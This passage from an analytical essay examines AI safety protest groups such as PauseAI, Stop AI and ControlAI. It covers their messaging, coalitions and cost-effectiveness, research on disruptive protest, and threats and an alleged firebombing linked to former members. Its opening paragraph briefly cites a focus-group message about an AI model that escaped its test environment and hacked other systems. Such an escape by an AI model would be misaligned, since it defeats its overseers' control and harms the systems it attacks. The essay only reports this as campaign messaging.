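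The order of the argument may matter as well. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages to groups of conservative and liberal Americans and recorded their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with men and women on both sides. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an AI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. These were focus groups, so they can't show how common the reaction is, but they suggest that campaigners can start from everyday worries without leaving out the danger they care about most.

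None of this shows that a movement that starts with jobs will end up only about jobs. PauseAI UK's coalition with Pull The Plug is a small test. Before their joint march in February 2026, Miller kept a separate sign-up page and separate demands so people could tell the groups apart. By the end of the year the groups were marching separately, and PauseAI UK's demand had not changed.

A coalition that lasted for one march is too little evidence to rule out capture, which Leicht expected to happen gradually as a movement grew. Pull The Plug's December march with Extinction Rebellion does show that the other grievances can draw protesters without PauseAI's help. If those grievances grow faster than concern about extinction, politicians may address them first, and PauseAI could lose influence over the debate even if it keeps full control of its own message.

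### Can a broad campaign stay out of party politics?

Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its solutions. This guards against the worst kind of capture, because even a newcomer who cares mostly about jobs has to support a pause. He also thinks that a pause is already popular and that the group's task is to turn this support into action. If he is right, organisers aren't manufacturing opinion in the way Leicht fears.

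Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks many experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects. She told Transformer that the climate movement's varied groups held together because nearly everyone in them wanted to slow and reverse warming. She was unsure whether people worried about AI could agree on a single goal, but thought they might if the groups met regularly. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, was more pessimistic. He expected people with a poor understanding of the problem to overwhelm any broad alliance, and cited the dispute over data centres' water use as an example.

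Both sides fear polarisation. De Simone said that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) concludes that politicising AI makes people harder to mobilise. That is a warning to PauseAI, but it doesn't clearly favour the insiders, because elections and disputes over data centres can make AI a partisan issue even if no safety group holds a protest. ControlAI has so far avoided the problem in Britain by recruiting from all the main parties.

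### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Some critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, where donors compare ways of doing good, argue that even if PauseAI helps, its money would do more elsewhere.

ControlAI is an obvious alternative. Three staff worked for 16 months to get its 125 signatures, which is 48 months of work in total, or less than two weeks per signature. Counting all of its 9 to 15 employees raises this to between one and two months, though many of them were working on other things. PauseAI has no result as easy to count. If PauseAI UK had spent its entire annual budget of about £100,000 on the November march, each of the 1,000 marchers would have cost about £100. A marcher can't be directly compared with an MP's signature, and nobody knows how much either lowers the risk from AI. lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction,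 but their evidence is about how quickly it recruits politicians.

The sums are also small. PauseAI's total spending over three years was under 1% of what Leading the Future had at its launch. Moving all of it to insiders would pay for a few more advisers at most. The objection matters more for the next donor, who has to decide whether to fund the staff of ten that Miller wants. ControlAI's briefings have at least produced named supporters and draft laws, which is a reason to fund more of them first. The case for funding PauseAI instead is that those supporters may need voters behind them when a government has to choose between a ban and the AI industry. No government has yet faced enough pressure to test this.

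## Do radical tactics damage the cause?

Some people who fear that activism will hurt AI safety think even lawful protest makes the cause look fringe. Others accept marches but expect blockades to put people off. Since November 2025, when police looked into threats against OpenAI, critics have also worried that one violent person could discredit the whole movement, and that talk of extinction might drive people to violence. Researchers have run good experiments on disruptive protest, but the claim that talk of extinction might lead to violence rests almost entirely on argument.

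### Does any protest look like a fringe?

One critic who shared PauseAI's goal and liked some of its members still wanted it to change nearly everything it did. In an online forum, the critic argued that the public increasingly associates activists with ruined artworks, blocked roads and lies about their opponents. PauseAI does none of this, but it uses the slogans and look of groups that do. The critic expected this resemblance to make people distrust PauseAI, and then the case for AI safety as well.

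The British activist who thought protests help people voice their private worries replied that this didn't match experience. Britain has a large march most weeks, and people who disagree with the marchers usually argue about the goal. Those who disliked PauseAI mostly thought it naive, raised technical objections or suspected that Elon Musk was behind it. The activist admitted that PauseAI copies Extinction Rebellion's look because it makes it obvious what is going on and produces better pictures.

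A second critic worried more about first impressions. Many people have not heard that AI might cause extinction, and if they first hear it from strange people with placards, more careful advocates may find them harder to persuade later. Passers-by can see that the protesters oppose something, but they cannot see that many scientists agree with them. The critic also expected AI companies to compare protesters with the Unabomber, who killed people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

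A PauseAI organiser called the fear of backfire baseless and said that small protests are the only way to get large ones. A commenter who had joined protests against an American internet piracy bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart remembered both starting large. The organiser answered that sudden crowds draw on older networks. The commenter agreed that Stuttgart's protesters had a long history of environmental campaigning, but still thought that a movement that stays small for many months will probably never grow.

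PauseAI's San Francisco protests fitted that prediction, drawing a steady 25 to 40 people, but its London protests didn't, as they grew sharply after a slow start. Alarming news helped, as the commenter would expect, but an existing group had to organise the marches.

Neither side had much evidence about backfire. A PauseAI volunteer suggested handing out flyers in a busy street and recording the reactions, and reported that a quarter to a half of people were open to the extinction argument. But people who stop to talk to a volunteer are not a representative sample. The research on large American movements is better evidence, and it found little backlash against peaceful protest. Those movements, however, dealt with familiar subjects, so the research doesn't fully resolve the worry about first impressions.

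### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI practises civil disobedience, openly and nonviolently breaking the law to make a political point. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had wanted to do this within PauseAI. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The founders took their methods from Gene Sharp's 1973 handbook of nonviolent action, which includes sit-ins, obstruction and deliberately seeking imprisonment. Stop AI's demand also goes further than PauseAI's. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, quotes the group's leader, Matthew Hall, calling for a permanent global ban on superintelligence.

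The group justifies its blockades as self-defence. Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, told reporters she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that," she said, according to KQED. Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives.

He and others blocked OpenAI's doors several times between October 2024 and February 2025. On 22 February they chained and locked the front doors of its San Francisco headquarters and sat down outside them. Police said they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have stopped much work. Its main value to Stop AI was the publicity and the court case that followed.

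The defendants admitted blocking the doors and planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. One supporter hoped that winning would leave the group legally free to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances. A commenter who had worked as a law clerk pointed out that an acquittal doesn't bind other courts, and that OpenAI could still remove the protesters or sue them. Stop AI wanted the trial even if it set no precedent, because a jury of ordinary people would have to consider the danger of extinction.

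Stop AI wanted Sam Altman to testify. In November 2025 a member of the defence team walked on stage during a public talk in San Francisco and served him with a subpoena. This made national news, but the court quashed the subpoena the next month. In June 2026 Kaufmyn became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that about 20 members held a press conference that morning and that no other news outlet came.

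The jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. The announcement doesn't mention the necessity defence, so it doesn't show whether the judge let the jury consider it. Kaufmyn later served a two-week jail sentence.

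Reichstadter's hunger strike in 2025 was confrontational but lawful. He fasted outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to development. Amodei didn't respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, saying his body was beginning to shut down. A hunger strike puts only the striker at risk, so bystanders have less reason to resent it than a blocked road or door. But it depends on the company or the public caring what happens to the striker, and Anthropic could wait for Reichstadter to stop.

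### What disruption does to support

The best-known experiments support the critics. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reported six, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia. Americans recruited online read about protests for left-wing and right-wing causes. Some protests were moderate, while others involved extreme actions such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five, they also reduced support for the cause itself, largely regardless of people's prior views on it. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, participants saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less.

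In real life, however, many people never hear about a moderate protest. Özden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objected that the experiments remove this difference in reach by showing every participant a protest. A blockade might put off a larger share of the people who hear about it and still win more supporters overall, because the press covers it much more. But the extra coverage helps only if some of those people become more supportive, and it hurts the cause if nearly all of them turn against it.

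Disruption could also affect other groups in the same movement. The effect of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates, good or bad, is called the radical flank effect. Extreme members could help moderates bargain, as in Elmore's example of the animal movement. They could also improve public opinion of moderates, since a group that marches may look more reasonable next to one that chains doors. But moderates could instead lose support through guilt by association.

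Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested how radical tactics affect public opinion in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, some participants read about an animal rights group that held peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read about one that blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The second experiment used climate groups.

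People supported the moderate group more when they had first read about radical tactics. Its average support score was 5.25 instead of 5.01 in the animal rights experiment, and 73.15 instead of 69.31, on a different scale, in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). In the first experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. A more radical goal had no clear effect on support for the moderates, so PauseAI shouldn't expect to benefit just because Stop AI wants a permanent ban.

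These results are compatible with those of Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, since people can like the radicals less and the moderates more. Two of the same researchers worked on both studies. The effect on the cause remains uncertain. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes a study by Nylund and colleagues in which extreme protests reduced support for the movement but raised people's concern about the climate.

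In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a group opposed to new oil and gas projects, disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. Social Change Lab used YouGov surveys of about 1,400 British adults before and after the disruption, and found that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The surveys had no comparison group, so other news, such as that month's UN climate summit, may have contributed.

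PauseAI would benefit in the same way only if the public noticed Stop AI and could tell the two groups apart. Friends of the Earth was already well known, while PauseAI and Stop AI are both obscure and have similar names. Simpson and colleagues warn that their study design makes a good result for moderates more likely, because participants read about the moderate and radical groups one after the other. If more time passed between hearing about each group, people might remember only that AI protesters do alarming things. Opponents can encourage this by deliberately linking moderates to radicals.

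At least one Stop AI protest gave a moderate group some publicity. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* opens with Kaufmyn speaking from jail, then gives most of the segment to Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who explains superintelligence and asks viewers to contact their lawmakers. But only one reporter was at Kaufmyn's press conference, so the blockades have probably had too small an audience to do much good or harm.

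### The threats against OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

Stop AI attracted far more attention when Kirchner, one of its founders, disappeared. In November 2025, he allegedly hit Hall, who had refused to give him access to the group's money. Hall said that Kirchner had lost faith in nonviolence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner. On 21 November he missed a court hearing about the blockades, and members found his home unlocked and empty. The group said it had told the police and warned the major AI companies that he might be dangerous.

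OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that day. According to WIRED, an internal message claimed that Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and a member of OpenAI's security team later told staff there was no sign of "active threat activity". A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner because he had missed the hearing. As of June 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen him since he vanished.

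Stop AI disavowed Kirchner's actions "in the strongest possible terms" but told him that its members cared about him and asked him to get in touch. It ended its statement by promising that it would win and would never pause, which a forum commenter thought inappropriate when OpenAI's staff had reason to be afraid. PauseAI US condemned all violence and threats. It said it had never worked with Stop AI, but acknowledged organising a lawful protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before he co-founded the group.

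Five months after the lockdown, early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco home and set an exterior gate on fire. Prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that court documents quote him writing about "our impending extinction".

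Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI (Newsday (2026)), and later said that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had telephoned his hotel, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). The case had not reached trial in July, when a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

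Both groups condemned the attack and said that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used their public forums. PauseAI said he joined its server on the chat platform Discord two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he introduced himself on its forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone firmly said yes.

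Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters wanted to ask her about the attack. Violence can discredit people who had nothing to do with it in this way, even if readers eventually learn that the groups are separate. The violent protests of the 1960s, which cost Democrats votes, suggest that the damage can be serious when violence is widespread.

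A single attack in San Francisco doesn't seem to have stopped the campaigns from growing, at least in Britain. In the following seven months, more than 70 parliamentarians backed a ban on superintelligence and PauseAI held its largest march. The September surge in sign-ups makes it hard to tell whether support would have grown faster without the attack. An attack in Britain by a known campaigner could also have a very different effect.

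### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, holds the campaigners partly responsible. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore urges activists to take in how soon extinction might come, and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's repeated warnings that it is imminent. She sees the lockdown at OpenAI as a warning sign.

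Believing that AI will soon kill everyone could plausibly put a person under strain. Kirchner often talked about AI killing his sister, and friends saw him suffering from his conviction that the end was near. Someone who expects everyone to die within three years may also conclude that peaceful methods are too slow. But Kirchner and Moreno-Gama are only two of the very many people who have heard the same warnings. Moreno-Gama's defence also blames psychosis, and no court has yet decided what he did or why.

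Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against equating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He compared them to the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence in the 19th century after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery. On this view, dismissing the campaigners could make extremism more likely.

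Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". That may work for some people, but evidently not for everyone. If the allegations are right, Kirchner turned away from nonviolence after helping to run a nonviolent group for more than a year, and Moreno-Gama had found two groups that offered peaceful ways to act. These cases can't show how often organising steers people away from violence, because the people it did steer away wouldn't appear in the news.

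Weiss-Blatt's argument would also apply well beyond the protesters. AI researchers give similar warnings, and Kaufmyn justified her blockade by quoting Altman's remark that the worst outcome would be "lights out for all of us". If campaigners stopped talking about extinction, frightened people would still hear about it, but from sources that give them no way to act. And if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it has an obvious downside.

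Campaigners do control their own messages. PauseAI US turns away placards that show blood or use figurative language that someone could mistake for a threat. At Stop AI's press conference in June, by contrast, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", although he called only for nonviolent action. Disagreement over Kirchner's gloomy messages had contributed to his break with Stop AI, and Hall said afterwards that the group would put more emphasis on the better future that is still possible. That change may or may not make violence less likely, but Stop AI would probably lose little support by making it, since extinction was the least effective message in both the American and the British surveys.
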